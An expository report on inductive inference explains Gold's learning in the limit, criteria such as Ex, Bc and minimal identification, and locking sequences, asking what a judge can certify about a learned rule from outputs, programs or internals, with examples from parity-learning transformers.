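# Extensional and intensional verification of learned rules: what a judge can certify from outputs

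## What are the learner, the judge and the rule?

Verifying a learned rule means finding out whether a system that learned from examples has picked up what its teacher intended. The system might be a child learning a grammar, or it might be a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training. Whoever checks the system usually has little evidence beyond its answers, and the check involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The extensional question concerns only which output goes with which input, and asks whether the system will answer correctly, including on inputs nobody has tried. The intensional question is how the system computes its outputs, which can differ between two systems even if they give identical answers to every input.

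Learning theory, a branch of mathematical logic and computer science, provides a precise setting for questions of this kind. The setting goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language Identification in the Limit", which describes learning as a game.

### Gold's game

A teacher has a set in mind, the target, and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, the learner guesses what the set is. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), a unit of lecture notes named after Gold's paper, gives an example with numbers. The teacher reveals 6, and the learner guesses the set that contains only 6. After 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and keeps that guess after 60. The teacher then reveals 14, which is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers and keeps that guess after 1002. The teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is right. At best,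 the learner reaches a correct guess, which nothing later will contradict.

In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) divides Gold's model into the learner's environment, the learner, and a criterion of success. The environment is an infinite sequence of items, and Gold allowed two main sorts. A text lists every member of the target at least once, in any order, and no non-members. An informant lists every item and labels each as a member or non-member. For the even numbers, a text might begin 6, 18, 2, 2, 40, and an informant might begin 6 (yes), 7 (no), 18 (yes).

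The learner is any function f that takes the items so far and returns a hypothesis:

hₙ = f(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point N onwards, hₙ is correct and never changes again. Gold called this identification in the limit. To identify a target, the learner must succeed on every text for it (or every informant, in that version), whatever the order of the data. To identify a class of targets, it must identify every target in the class. The difficulty comes from requiring one learner to handle the whole class, because, as Johnson points out, any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that names it at once and ignores the data. The definition sets no upper limit on N and does not require the learner to know that N has passed. Later theorists loosened the criterion in several ways, for instance by letting the learner switch forever between different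 correct programs.

In Gold's version, each hypothesis is a computer program. It is either a tester, which determines whether any given string belongs to the set, or a generator, which prints the members of the set one after another. Either kind commits the learner to a classification of infinitely many strings it has never seen.

### Four programs for one set

In this example, the target is the set of strings of the letters a and b in which a occurs an even number of times. The set includes abba, as well as the empty string and bbb, because zero is even. It does not include ab or abaab. Here are four programs a learner might end up with.

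- **Program 1** holds one bit, which starts at 0. It flips the bit at each a, ignores everything else, and accepts the string if the bit is 0 at the end.
- **Program 2** counts the a's. At the end it divides the count by two and accepts if there is no remainder.
- **Program 3** never looks for an a. It works out whether the length of the string is even or odd, does the same for the number of b's, and accepts if the two match. Every letter that is not a b is an a, so they match exactly when the number of a's is even.
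- **Program 4** does what Program 1 does on strings of up to 20 letters, and rejects every longer string.

All four accept abba, but they carry different things along as they read it:

| What the program holds | after a | after ab | after abb | after abba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2: count of a's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Program 3: parity of length, parity of b's | odd, even | even, odd | odd, even | even, even |
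| Program 4: one bit, length so far | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

The four programs agree on all 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 letters. At length 21, Program 4 is wrong on exactly half the strings, the 1,048,576 with an even number of a's. A single test, the string of 21 b's, is enough to expose it. But that test would miss a later cut-off, and for any length there is a program with a later cut-off that passes every test up to that length. The input gap is the step from tested inputs to all inputs.

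The same family of cut-offs shows why the difference between a text and an informant matters. No learner can identify from text the class that contains the full target and every truncated version of it: the members with at most one letter, those with at most two, and so on. The proof adapts the argument Johnson gives for Gold's best-known theorem. The teacher presents the one-letter version until the learner settles on it, then the two-letter version until the learner settles on that, and so on. If at some stage the learner never settles on the current version, because it keeps naming a smaller one or has already guessed the full set, the teacher stays with that version forever and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner always moves up, it changes its guess infinitely often on a text for the full set, and so fails to identify the full set.

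With an informant, this problem disappears. The learner names the full set until it receives a string with an even number of a's labelled "no". After that, it names the lowest cut-off that covers all the "yes" strings so far, and it settles once a string of the greatest permitted length has appeared. The full set differs from Program 4's set only in strings such as 21 b's, which never appear in a text for Program 4's set.

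### Same answers, different procedure

Programs 1, 2 and 3 give the same answer for every string of a's and b's, however long, so any difference between them must be in something other than their answers. A second gap, the procedure gap, lies between giving the same answers and using the same procedure.

The logician Alonzo Church gave the distinction a standard form in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941). Two functions are the same "in extension" if they apply to the same range of arguments and return the same value for each. They can still differ "in intension" if their rules differ in meaning. Church found the idea of a difference in meaning vague and declined to say which version of it was the true one. On his account, there are many notions of intension, some stricter than others.

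The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives a smaller example, in which one rule adds 1 to a number and another adds 2 and then subtracts 1. The entry also warns that philosophers of language and logicians use "intensional" differently. Philosophers of language often call two functions intensionally equivalent if they agree in every possible world. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so the two rules are equivalent in this sense, as are Programs 1 to 3, and the difference between them would be "hyperintensional". Logicians call that difference intensional, and theirs is the useful sense for programs.

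Church was right to be cautious, because it is not obvious that Programs 1 and 2 are different procedures. If Program 2's count is written in binary, its last digit flips at every a, exactly as Program 1's bit does, so Program 1 is Program 2 without the other digits. One could call them different because Program 2 needs more memory (20 binary digits after a million a's, while Program 1 still needs one), or the same because the extra digits never affect the verdict. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes cases in which reasonable people disagree in this way, and argues that no equivalence relation on programs (no clean sorting of them into groups of "the same") captures what we mean by an algorithm. A later paper, also called *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), calls sameness of outputs far too coarse, because it would equate a fast method for finding the shortest network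 of links between points with a brute-force search through all the possibilities. The other standard choice is to count two programs as the same only if their code is identical. The paper proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A judge who wants to know whether a learner uses "the intended rule" therefore has to specify first which differences count.

The line between extensional and intensional also depends on what counts as output. Johnson describes two grammars that both produce exactly the strings with an even number of a's. One adds a pair of a's to the same end each time, and the other adds one a to each side, so the first builds aaaa as [[aa]aa] and the second as [a[aa]a]. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected on similar grounds to learning models of Gold's type. He thought they dealt with sets of sentences and missed the state of the speaker's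 mind that lies behind the sentences. Johnson replies that Gold's mathematics leaves open what a sentence is. If the data include the brackets, the two grammars no longer produce the same strings, and a learner that settled on the wrong grammar would produce the wrong strings. Likewise, if Program 1 printed its bit after every letter, part of its procedure would become output.

The range of arguments in Church's definition also matters. Suppose a third letter, c, starts to appear in the strings. Programs 1 and 2 ignore it. Program 3 counts it towards the length but not among the b's, so it treats every c as an a. Programs 1 and 2 therefore accept the one-letter string c, while Program 3 rejects it. A difference in procedure that no test on a's and b's could have revealed now produces an error, which is one practical reason to care about procedure.

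### What the judge may see

This report adds a judge to Gold's two-player game. The judge must decide whether the learner has learned the target rule. To certify that it has, the judge must use finite evidence to reach a verdict that, under stated assumptions, no later observation can overturn. How much the judge can certify depends on what it may observe.

The judge with the least access sees only one run, made up of the items that happen to arrive and the learner's answers. If no string in the run is longer than 20 letters, this judge cannot tell the four programs apart. A judge who can choose the questions can submit 21 b's, but only if they think of a cut-off at that length. Choosing the questions does not help with the procedure gap as long as the questions are strings of a's and b's.

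In Gold's setting the learner also states its hypothesis as a program, which the judge may be allowed to read. The judge would then see Program 4's length check and Program 3's handling of b's. Programs this small are easy to read, but in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we cannot decide whether two given rules are equal.

Last, the judge may have access to the internals, the values that the system holds while it computes. The judge may even change one of these values partway through and watch what happens to the output, which researchers call an intervention. Adding 1 to Program 2's count halfway through a string reverses the verdict. Adding 2 leaves the verdict unchanged, although the count is now wrong. Program 1 cannot store a 2. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that records of internal states can separate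 two hypotheses about a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, even when its visible behaviour fits both on every test. It does not claim that present tools for reading those states are good enough to give guarantees. A judge might also see something between answers and internals, such as how long a computation takes or some of its steps, and *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) adds such observations to Gold's informant.

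### From Gold's learner to a trained network

A network trained on labelled strings resembles a learner with an informant, but its list of strings is finite and training ends when the engineers end it, so the idea of success in the limit does not apply. The larger difference is that Gold's learner outputs a grammar or program for the whole set, while the network outputs an answer for each string it is given, such as yes for abba. The network's weights determine its answer to every input it can take, and in that sense they are a program, but nobody wrote them in terms of a's, b's and parities, and nobody can simply read them in those terms.

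Producing correct outputs can also be easier than naming the rule. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, the learner must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the target language, but it never has to say what that language is. The paper proves that some learner can do this for every countable list of candidate languages, even though no learner can identify the target for some of these lists.

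Anyone who judges a trained network faces the input gap. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment on transformers, the network design that underlies current language models, using 50 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, as Program 1 recognises ours). The researchers trained the transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They needed the longer strings because a network that behaved like Program 4 with its cut-off at 200 would score perfectly on everything shorter. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, for transformers that store numbers at a fixed precision, agreement on every string up to a certain length guarantees agreement on all strings.

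The procedure gap also exists in networks, where researchers have discussed or found procedures similar to the toy programs. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) notes that a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, could compute parity by flipping an internal switch, as Program 1 does. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports something closer to Program 2 in models trained to keep track of a state as they read the symbols r and s. In the successful models, simple regressions on the values entering the last block recovered running counts of the symbols almost perfectly, with an R² of .97 to .99 (1 would be a perfect fit). The parities of those counts could not be recovered better than chance until the final layer, so these models count first and reduce the counts to odd or even at the end.

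Networks trained on the same task can learn different procedures. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that language models trained to track permutations (successive reorderings of a set of items) learned one of two mechanisms. Some models combined the reorderings in groups across successive layers. Others first computed parity as a shortcut in the early layers, then worked out what parity left undetermined. The first kind tended to generalise better, so a difference in procedure between trained networks can be an early sign of a difference in their answers.

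## What counts as convergence, and does any criterion look past behaviour?

Networks that track permutations by different mechanisms can give the same answers, so a judge who cares about the mechanism needs a standard of success that depends on it. Gold's standard concerns the program a learner settles on, and a program describes a procedure, so it might seem to be such a standard. Theorists have since proposed many stricter and looser standards and proved which ones let a learner master more.

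Most of this work concerns functions on the natural numbers rather than sets of strings, but a set is easily turned into a function. Suppose we list all strings of a's and b's in order of length (the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb and so on), and let f(x) be 1 if string number x has an even number of a's and 0 otherwise. Then f begins 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and a learner that receives these values in turn has an informant for the even-a set. Below, f is the target and M is the learner. Programs are numbered too, and φₚ is the function that program p computes. Most of the differences between the criteria arise because some programs run forever on some inputs without giving an answer.

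### The criteria

After receiving f(0), …, f(n−1), the learner outputs a program hₙ or, in the last row of the table, a guess at the next value. The definitions come from a survey by Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), *Learning Recursive Functions*, and a comparison of criteria by Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*.

| Criterion | M succeeds on f if | What a judge watching the outputs sees |
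|---|---|---|
| Finite identification | the first program M gives twice in a row computes f, and M keeps it forever | a repetition, which marks the end of learning |
| Ex (explanatory) | there is a p with φₚ = f, and hₙ = p for all but finitely many n | program texts that stop changing, with nothing to mark the last change |
| Finite vacillation | hₙ computes f for all but finitely many n, and M uses only finitely many different programs | a few texts that may alternate forever |
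| Bc (behaviourally correct) | hₙ computes f for all but finitely many n | possibly a new text at every step |
| Ex* | hₙ = p for all but finitely many n, and φₚ(x) = f(x) for all but finitely many x | one final text, which may fail some tests |
| Next-value prediction | M's guess at f(n) is right for all but finitely many n | answers only, with no mistakes after some point |

Finite identification is the most convenient criterion for a judge, but it rules out some very simple classes. By a theorem that Zeugmann and Zilles credit to Lindner, no class with an accumulation point is finitely identifiable. An accumulation point is a function in the class that other members match for arbitrarily long stretches before they differ from it. The even-a rule and its truncated versions form such a class. Suppose a learner correctly identifies the full rule by repeating a program after n values. A truncated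 version with a later cut-off begins with the same n values, so the learner repeats the same program on that version, for which the program is wrong. With an informant, a learner can identify this class in the limit, so Ex covers more than finite identification.

Finite identification can also succeed on classes that seem too large to learn. A function f is self-describing if its first value is the number of a program for it, that is, if φ_f(0) = f. For every computable function g, there is a self-describing function that consists of one number followed by all the values of g. Yet a learner can identify every self-describing function by reading f(0) and repeating that number forever. Such classes are artificial, but they help prove that more classes can be learned under one criterion than under another.

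Letting a learner alternate among finitely many programs gains nothing when the targets are functions. Zeugmann and Zilles credit this result to Barzdin and Podnieks, and one can prove it by building a second learner that watches the first:

1. The second learner keeps a list of every program the first has output. It runs each of them on the inputs whose values it knows, for a little longer at every step, and strikes out any program that returns a wrong value.
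2. Its own hypothesis is a single program that runs all the survivors side by side and returns whichever answer comes first.
3. The list is finite, so additions and deletions both come to an end, and the text of the hypothesis stops changing.
4. By then no survivor ever returns a wrong value, although some may return none, and at least one survivor is correct everywhere. The combined program therefore computes f.

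The argument fails when the learner has only a text for a set, because nothing in the text can contradict a program that accepts too many strings. Case proved that a learner allowed to alternate among n + 1 programs can learn some classes from text that no learner limited to n programs can.

### Patching the errors away

Science and child development both offer reasons for tolerating errors. *Criteria of Learning*, a textbook chapter, points out that physicists kept using Newtonian mechanics in explanations long after they knew it failed for the dispersion of X-rays. It is also doubtful that children settle on exactly their parents' grammar, or on any single grammar.

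Ex* allows the final program finitely many errors, and giving no answer counts as an error. Program 4, which rejects every string of more than 20 letters, would still fail, because it is wrong on infinitely many strings. A program wrong only on the string of 21 b's would pass. Case and Smith proved that each additional permitted error makes new classes learnable. *Strong Separation of Learning Classes* tentatively concludes from this that designers of artificial intelligence should not be too perfectionistic about a learner's final program.

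If some learner can Ex*-identify a class, then some learner can also Bc-identify it, even though Bc permits no errors once the learner has converged. Case and colleagues credit the observation to John Steel, while Zeugmann and Zilles trace it to Barzdin. The proof turns an Ex* learner M into a Bc learner M′.

1. After n values of f, M′ takes M's current program, q, and wraps it in a new one. On any input below n, the new program looks up the answer in a table of the data so far. On any other input, it runs q.
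2. From some step N onwards, M always outputs the same program p, so q = p.
3. Program p has finitely many errors. Let e be the largest input on which it is wrong or gives no answer.
4. Once n is larger than both N and e, the table covers every error of p, and p is right on everything outside the table. From then on, every program M′ outputs computes f.
5. The table grows at each step, so the text keeps changing. M′ satisfies Bc but not Ex.

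Suppose the program M has settled on for the even-a rule has two faults: it gives the wrong answer on ba and never answers on the string of 21 b's. These are strings number 5 and number 4,194,302 in the list. Once the data include the second string, every program that M′ outputs is correct on all strings. Each consists of a table with more than four million entries and a rule that still has both faults. A judge who applies Bc has to give each of these programs the same mark as Program 1.

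M′ cannot stop adding to the table, because it cannot determine where the last error lies. It can find a wrong answer by running p and comparing its output with the correct value, but it cannot distinguish an input on which p never answers from one on which p is slow. If it patches every input on which p seems slow, it may go on patching forever. No method can turn every Ex*-learner into an Ex-learner for the same class, since Case and Smith showed that some classes can be Ex*-identified but not Ex-identified.

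The gap closes if every hypothesis returns an output for every input. Case and colleagues call learners that output only such programs Popperian, after Karl Popper, who held that scientific explanations must be open to refutation. For Popperian learners, Ex, Ex* and Bc all cover the same classes. This is because a new learner can list every program the original could output on any data, along with every version of those programs with finitely many outputs changed. All of these programs halt on every input, so the new learner can always output the first one on the list that fits the data so far, and it will eventually settle on a correct one. The same holds for a learner whose hypotheses are all neural networks of one design, provided each network returns an output for every input.

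If a Popperian learner changes its program at most n times and ends with at most m errors, another learner can end with no errors after at most (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1 changes. The original learner outputs up to n + 1 programs, and each may need up to m patches. For example, if the original learner makes at most one change and ends with at most two errors, the other needs at most five changes. Case and colleagues prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

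### A class that separates Bc from Ex

For programs that may fail to halt, Bc covers strictly more than Ex*, and so more than Ex. The separating class, from Case and Smith's 1983 paper, uses a stronger kind of self-description. It contains every function f for which all but finitely many of the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … are each the number of a program that computes f.

A Bc learner for this class repeats the latest value it has received. From some point on, that value is always a program for f, although it may be a different program each time.

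No learner can Ex*-identify the class. Case and colleagues attribute the argument to Harrington and Case. Given any learner M, we build a function g in stages, using programs that can refer to their own numbers. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's, which Case extended, guarantees that such programs exist. Each stage starts with two new programs, q and r. Program q continues the part of g built so far with the value q, over and over, and program r continues it with the value r. We feed M longer and longer stretches of both continuations. If M changes its hypothesis on one of them, say the one from q, we add that stretch to g, let q compute g from then on, and start the next stage.

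If every stage ends, every value of g is a program for g, so g belongs to the class. But M changes its hypothesis at every stage, so it never settles. If some stage never ends, both continuations belong to the class, because almost every value of the first is q, a program for the first, and almost every value of the second is r, a program for the second. M keeps one program for both. The two functions differ on infinitely many inputs, so this program makes infinitely many errors on at least one of them.

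### Predicting the next value

A judge who sees only answers has no program texts to compare, so the natural test is to ask the learner for each value before revealing it. Podnieks proved that a class is Bc-learnable exactly when some predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

A Bc learner yields a predictor that runs the learner's current program on the next input and reports the result. Conversely, a predictor yields a Bc learner. After seeing n values of f, the learner outputs a program that stores them, uses the predictor to compute value n, adds the result to the list, and continues with value n + 1 until it reaches the required input. Once the predictor has made its last mistake, every prediction in this chain is correct, so the program computes f. Programs output from later starting points have different text but compute the same function.

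A predictor may give no output on some data. If it always gives one when the data come from a function in the class, a learner can satisfy Ex, which is stricter than Bc. Each mistake is detectable once the true value arrives, so the learner can keep the program it built just after the latest mistake. The program text never changes after the last mistake, as Ex requires. A fixed program text can therefore be a by-product of good prediction, and here it contains the whole predictor, whatever method the predictor uses.

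Harrington showed that if the learner may change its program forever, and each program may have finitely many errors, a single learner can succeed on every computable function. After seeing n values, the learner outputs a program. Given input y, this program searches the first n programs of the language for one that reproduces the data, giving each more time the larger y is, and then returns that program's answer. The search succeeds for large enough y, so the errors lie at smaller values of y, which can include the next input.

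Barzdin proved that no single Bc learner can learn all the self-describing functions and all the functions that are zero from some point on. If the universal learner's next-value predictions were eventually always right on every computable function, Podnieks's theorem would turn it into a Bc learner for all of them, which Barzdin's result rules out. So on some computable function, a judge who tests only the next value will record infinitely many failures, even though each of the learner's later programs is right on almost every input.

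### What Ex requires of the final program

Zeugmann and Zilles call the convergence in Ex syntactic and the convergence in Bc semantic. *When Unlearning Helps* (Baliga, Case and colleagues, 2006) uses the same two words and treats "semantic" as another name for "behavioural". The definition of Ex places only one condition on the final program p, which is that φₚ = f, so Ex is not an intensional criterion despite the word "syntactic". Programs 1, 2 and 3 all compute the even-a rule, so a learner that settles on any of them succeeds. A judge applying Ex compares the learner's hypotheses with one another to see whether they have stopped changing, then grades the last one by its outputs, without comparing it with the program the teacher had in mind.

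A program's text can also change while its procedure stays the same, because anyone can pad a program with instructions that never run. A learner that outputs Program 1 with one more idle line each time fails Ex, although the working part of the program never changes, while a learner that settles on the faulty rule with its four million table entries passes. Kötzing and Seidel (2020), in *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information*, note that a learner with no memory except its current hypothesis can use padding to store a finite amount of past data.

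Some criteria also restrict the route to the final program. Baliga and colleagues were motivated by children, who may say "caught", switch to "catched", and later return to "caught". A learner is U-shaped if it abandons a correct hypothesis for an incorrect one and then returns to a correct one. When the learner sees only positive examples (a text), banning this behaviour does not reduce what can be learned under Ex, but does under Bc. Kötzing and Seidel discuss a stronger ban, which forbids replacing a correct program with any other program, even an equivalent one. They find that for learners limited to finitely many memory states on a target, the first ban does not reduce what can be learned but the stronger one does. The stronger ban still lets the learner settle on any correct program, because it only requires keeping the first one found.

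### Asking for the smallest program

Minimality does distinguish between correct programs. It requires the learner to settle on the smallest program for the target, where a program's size is its number. Exactly one program qualifies, so a learner that settles on any other correct program fails.

Which procedure gives the smallest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for counting letters, the smallest program for the even-a rule may well count, as Program 2 does. In a language built around one-bit switches, the smallest may be Program 1.

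The language also determines what is learnable. The survey *Inductive Inference of Minimal Programs* reports that this differs even between languages that can express all the same functions. We can make any language favourable to learning by giving its program j the new number 2ʲ and assigning the remaining numbers, 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and so on, to programs for the constant functions 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Only 20 of the numbers below a million then belong to old programs, so at most 20 of the 999,980 constant functions listed there can have a smaller program than the listed one. The constant functions whose listed program is the smallest form an infinite class, and a learner can identify the smallest program for each of them from a single value. In other languages, a learner can find smallest programs only for finite classes.

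The difficulty again comes from programs that do not halt. To settle on the smallest correct program, a learner has to reject every smaller one. It can reject a program that gives a wrong answer, but it can never be sure that a program still running will not halt later. If every program in the language halts, the learner can name the smallest one that fits the data so far, and it will eventually settle on the smallest correct one. But no such language can express every computable function that always gives an answer. If ψₓ is the function that program x computes, then the function that maps each x to ψₓ(x) + 1 is computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from each ψₓ at input x, so no program in the language computes it.

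Freivalds proposed a looser requirement that does not depend on the programming language. The final program need only be nearly minimal, meaning no larger than h(m), where m is the size of the smallest correct program and h is some computable function. Compiling a program into another language changes its size by a computable amount, and a larger h can allow for that change. But allowing a larger h also makes the criterion a weaker test of procedure, because some h is large enough to accept all of Programs 1, 2 and 3.

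Even this requirement reduces what can be learned. Ambainis, Case and colleagues (2004), in *Parsimony hierarchies for inductive inference*, credit Kinber with proving that some classes of functions are learnable only if the final program may be larger. For grammars, *Convergence to Nearly Minimal Size Grammars by Vacillating Learning Machines* proves that requiring near-minimal size leaves learning power unchanged exactly when the final grammars may have any finite number of errors and there is a fixed limit on how many grammars the learner may alternate among. Freivalds responded to the problem with exact minimality by using a special family of programming languages, which Jain and Freivalds, in *Kolmogorov numberings and minimal identification*, describe as in some sense optimal. Translating a program into one of them from any other language increases its number by at most a constant factor.

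A hint about size helps much more. Freivalds, Botuscharov and Wiehagen (1998), in *Identifying nearly minimal Gödel numbers from additional information*, give the learner the values of f and some upper bound b on the size of its smallest program. The size of the final program must stay within a fixed function of b. For a wide class of programming languages, one learner can do this for every computable function, even when the fixed function is small. The construction that eliminated vacillation shows why a bound helps. Only the programs numbered 0 to b are candidates, so the learner can strike out those that give wrong answers and run the rest side by side. The combined program is correct, and its size stays within a computable function of b. But it may contain several different procedures for f, and the one that supplies the answer can vary with the input.

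## Can a judge tell that a learner has settled, and settled on the right answers?

Apart from finite identification, every criterion described so far concerns what happens from some point onwards. But a judge has to give a verdict at a particular moment, from finitely many examples and hypotheses. The judge wants to know whether the learner has stopped changing its hypothesis, and whether that hypothesis is correct. Neither implies the other. A learner that always answers "the even numbers" settles at once and is usually wrong, while a Bc learner can become correct without ever settling.

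### What a record shows about settling

A learner settles if there is a time N such that hₙ = h_N for every later time n. No finite record of an unknown learner can prove or disprove that it settles. A learner that names Program 1 after its tenth example and repeats it for the next million may still change at the following one, and a learner that has changed its hypothesis a million times in a row may never change it again. A single event can prove that something happens or disprove that it never happens, but the claim that a learner settles combines both kinds of claim, because it says that a time comes after which the hypothesis never changes.

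| Claim about the run | Can a finite record prove it? | Can a finite record disprove it? | Can a judge's verdicts be right from some point on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner changes its hypothesis at least 3 times | Yes | No | Yes |
| It changes at most 3 times | No | Yes | Yes |
| It never changes after step 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| It changes only finitely often | No | No | No |

In the last column, the judge may revise its verdict a finite number of times, as Gold allowed the learner to do. For the first three claims, the judge starts with the answer that a single event could overturn, and switches if that event occurs.

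Even this leeway does not help with the last claim. Suppose the judge says "it will settle" or "it will not settle" after each hypothesis. A learner can defeat the judge by changing its hypothesis whenever the latest verdict is "it will settle" and repeating it whenever the latest verdict is "it will not settle". If the judge sticks to "it will settle", the learner changes its hypothesis forever, and if the judge sticks to "it will not settle", the learner settles. The judge therefore either ends with a wrong verdict or never stops changing its verdict.

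### When the judge knows something about the learner

The judge can do better if it knows how the learner works. In finite identification, the learner itself marks the end of learning. Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015) call this conclusive learning in *Learning Actions Models*. Their learner outputs "undecided" until it names a hypothesis, which it may do only once.

They apply the idea to a learner that must work out what an action does by observing the state of the world before and after it. A state specifies which of a finite list of facts are true, so three facts give eight possible states. A deterministic action has one outcome for each starting state, so once the learner has seen the action from all eight states, it knows the whole action and can name it. A coin toss can have two outcomes from the same starting state. As long as the coin has only come up heads, the observations also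 fit an action that always turns the coin heads up. A learner can name that action and switch when tails appears, which is enough for success in the limit, but it cannot announce that it has finished.

Bolander and Gierasimczuk show that a class is finitely identifiable exactly when some procedure produces, for each member, a finite set of observations that fits that member and no other. The observations a successful learner has seen when it names a member must form such a set. Otherwise they would also fit another member, and if that member were the target, the learner would have used its only guess on the wrong one. Conversely, a learner can use the procedure to wait until all the observations in one of these sets have appeared, then name the matching member. When such a learner answers, the judge can certify that it has settled and is correct, assuming that the target belongs to the class.

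A learner can identify any finite set of numbers from text by always guessing the set of numbers seen so far. But no learner can reliably announce that it has settled on the right set, because a new number may still appear.

A judge who knows a limit on how often the learner changes its hypothesis can also certify that it has settled once it reaches that limit. Suppose the target contains every positive number except at most three, and the learner has an informant. The learner starts with the set of all positive numbers and removes each number labelled "no". After the third "no", the judge can certify that the learner has settled. If the target leaves out only two numbers, the learner settles for good at the second "no", but the judge can never certify it, because a third might still come.

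The limit on the number of changes can also depend on the data. Suppose the target is the set of positive multiples of some unknown number, and the learner always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. Each change replaces the current divisor with a smaller one that divides it, so if the first number is 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, at most four changes can follow. The sequence 60, 90, 75, 35, 7 uses all four, moving the divisor from 60 to 30, 15, 5 and finally 1. The judge then knows that the target is the set of all positive whole numbers. If the target is the multiples of 6, however, the learner settles on 6 while the limit still allows two more changes, so the judge can never certify that it has settled.

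A limit on changes doesn't show that a learner is correct, since a learner that never changes its hypothesis satisfies every limit. The judge also needs a reason to believe the limit. Past runs can only disprove it, so the reason has to come from knowing how the learner is built or what class it is learning.

### Locking sequences

In 1975, Lenore and Manuel Blum proved a lemma that applies even when the judge knows much less about the learner. If a learner M identifies a set L from text, there is some finite sequence of members of L after which M's hypothesis is correct and no further members of L, in any order, can change it. Such a sequence is called a locking sequence for M on L. *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars* uses the lemma to prove Gold's theorem that no learner can identify a class containing all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

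The proof assumes that M has no locking sequence on L and constructs a text on which it fails.

1. Take any text t₀, t₁, t₂, … for L, and start a new sequence that is empty.
2. At stage n, add tₙ to the end of the new sequence.
3. If M's hypothesis on the new sequence is wrong, go to the next stage.
4. If the hypothesis is correct, the sequence is still not a locking sequence, so some further members of L would make M change its hypothesis. Add them, then go to the next stage.
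5. The finished sequence contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. At every stage M either has a wrong hypothesis or changes a correct one, so it never settles on a correct hypothesis. This contradicts the assumption that M identifies L.

For the divisor learner in the previous example, the sequence 12, 18 is a locking sequence for the multiples of 6, and so is the number 6 alone. Both have a greatest common divisor of 6, and seeing more multiples of 6 can't change it.

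A judge can search for a locking sequence if it can run the learner on invented data and list the members of L. It lists all finite sequences of members of L and takes the first as its candidate. It then tries longer and longer continuations from L, and moves to the next candidate if one of them makes M change its hypothesis. If M identifies L, a locking sequence exists, so the judge eventually reaches a candidate after which M keeps the same hypothesis on every continuation. That hypothesis must be correct, because the judge could extend the candidate into a full text for L on which M would never change its hypothesis again.

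The judge succeeds only in the limit, because one continuation can disprove a candidate but no finite number can confirm it. The search also assumes that M identifies L. Without that assumption, the judge might never settle on a candidate, or might settle on one that fixes M on a wrong hypothesis.

A judge who watches a single run cannot do even this much. Let p and q be two different programs for the set of all positive numbers. One learner always outputs p. Another outputs p as long as the data are exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on, and switches to q for good at the first departure from that order. Both identify the set of all positive numbers on every text. If the teacher presents the numbers in order, both learners output p forever, so a judge who sees only that run cannot distinguish them even in the limit. Yet the first learner is locked from the start, while the second is never locked, because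 a repeated 1 at any point would make it switch to q. A judge who can run the learners can distinguish them by giving each the sequence 1, 1, after which the first outputs p and the second outputs q.

*A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) notes that some texts contain no opening stretch that locks the learner. It credits Mark Fulk with proving that such a learner can always be replaced with one that becomes locked on every text for every set it learns. *Limit Learning Equivalence Structures* (2019) constructs such a replacement in a related setting. The new learner keeps a private data sequence and outputs the old learner's hypothesis on it. Whenever it finds an arrangement of the data so far that would make the old learner change its hypothesis, it adds that arrangement to the private sequence. If the old learner is the one that can switch from p to q, the new learner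 would soon try 1, 1 and move to q permanently. A judge who knows that a learner works this way can be sure that it will eventually become locked, but cannot tell when.

The lemma has versions for looser criteria. *Normal Forms for (Semantically) Witness-Based Learners in Inductive Inference* (2020) describes the Bc version, in which every continuation must produce a correct program but the programs may differ. *Learning from Informants* (2018) extends the lemma to learners with an informant, including those that may alternate among several hypotheses or end with errors. A Bc-locking sequence is harder for a judge to search for, because a different program no longer rules out a candidate sequence. The judge must show that the new program is wrong, which it cannot do if the program's only fault is that it never halts on some input.

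### Angluin's condition

Locking sequences also show a condition that a class must meet for a settled learner to be right. Suppose a sequence locks M on L, and let T be the finite set of numbers in the sequence. Suppose the class also contains a proper subset L′ of L that includes T. A teacher of L′ may present the locking sequence first and then the rest of L′. Every number presented belongs to L, so M keeps its hypothesis for L and is wrong forever. So if M identifies the class, the class contains no such L′.

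Dana Angluin made this the basis of her 1980 characterisation of the classes that a learner can identify from text. For each set Lᵢ in the class, there must be a finite set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ, called a tell-tale, such that

if Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ, then Lⱼ is not a proper subset of Lᵢ, for every Lⱼ in the class.

The tell-tale only has to rule out rivals that are smaller than Lᵢ. Finite identification is much stricter, because the observations must rule out every rival. This is the difference between a learner that will eventually be right and one that can announce that it is right. If the learner guesses a smaller or overlapping rival, an item outside that rival will eventually appear in the text and expose the mistake, but no item will expose a rival that contains all of Lᵢ.

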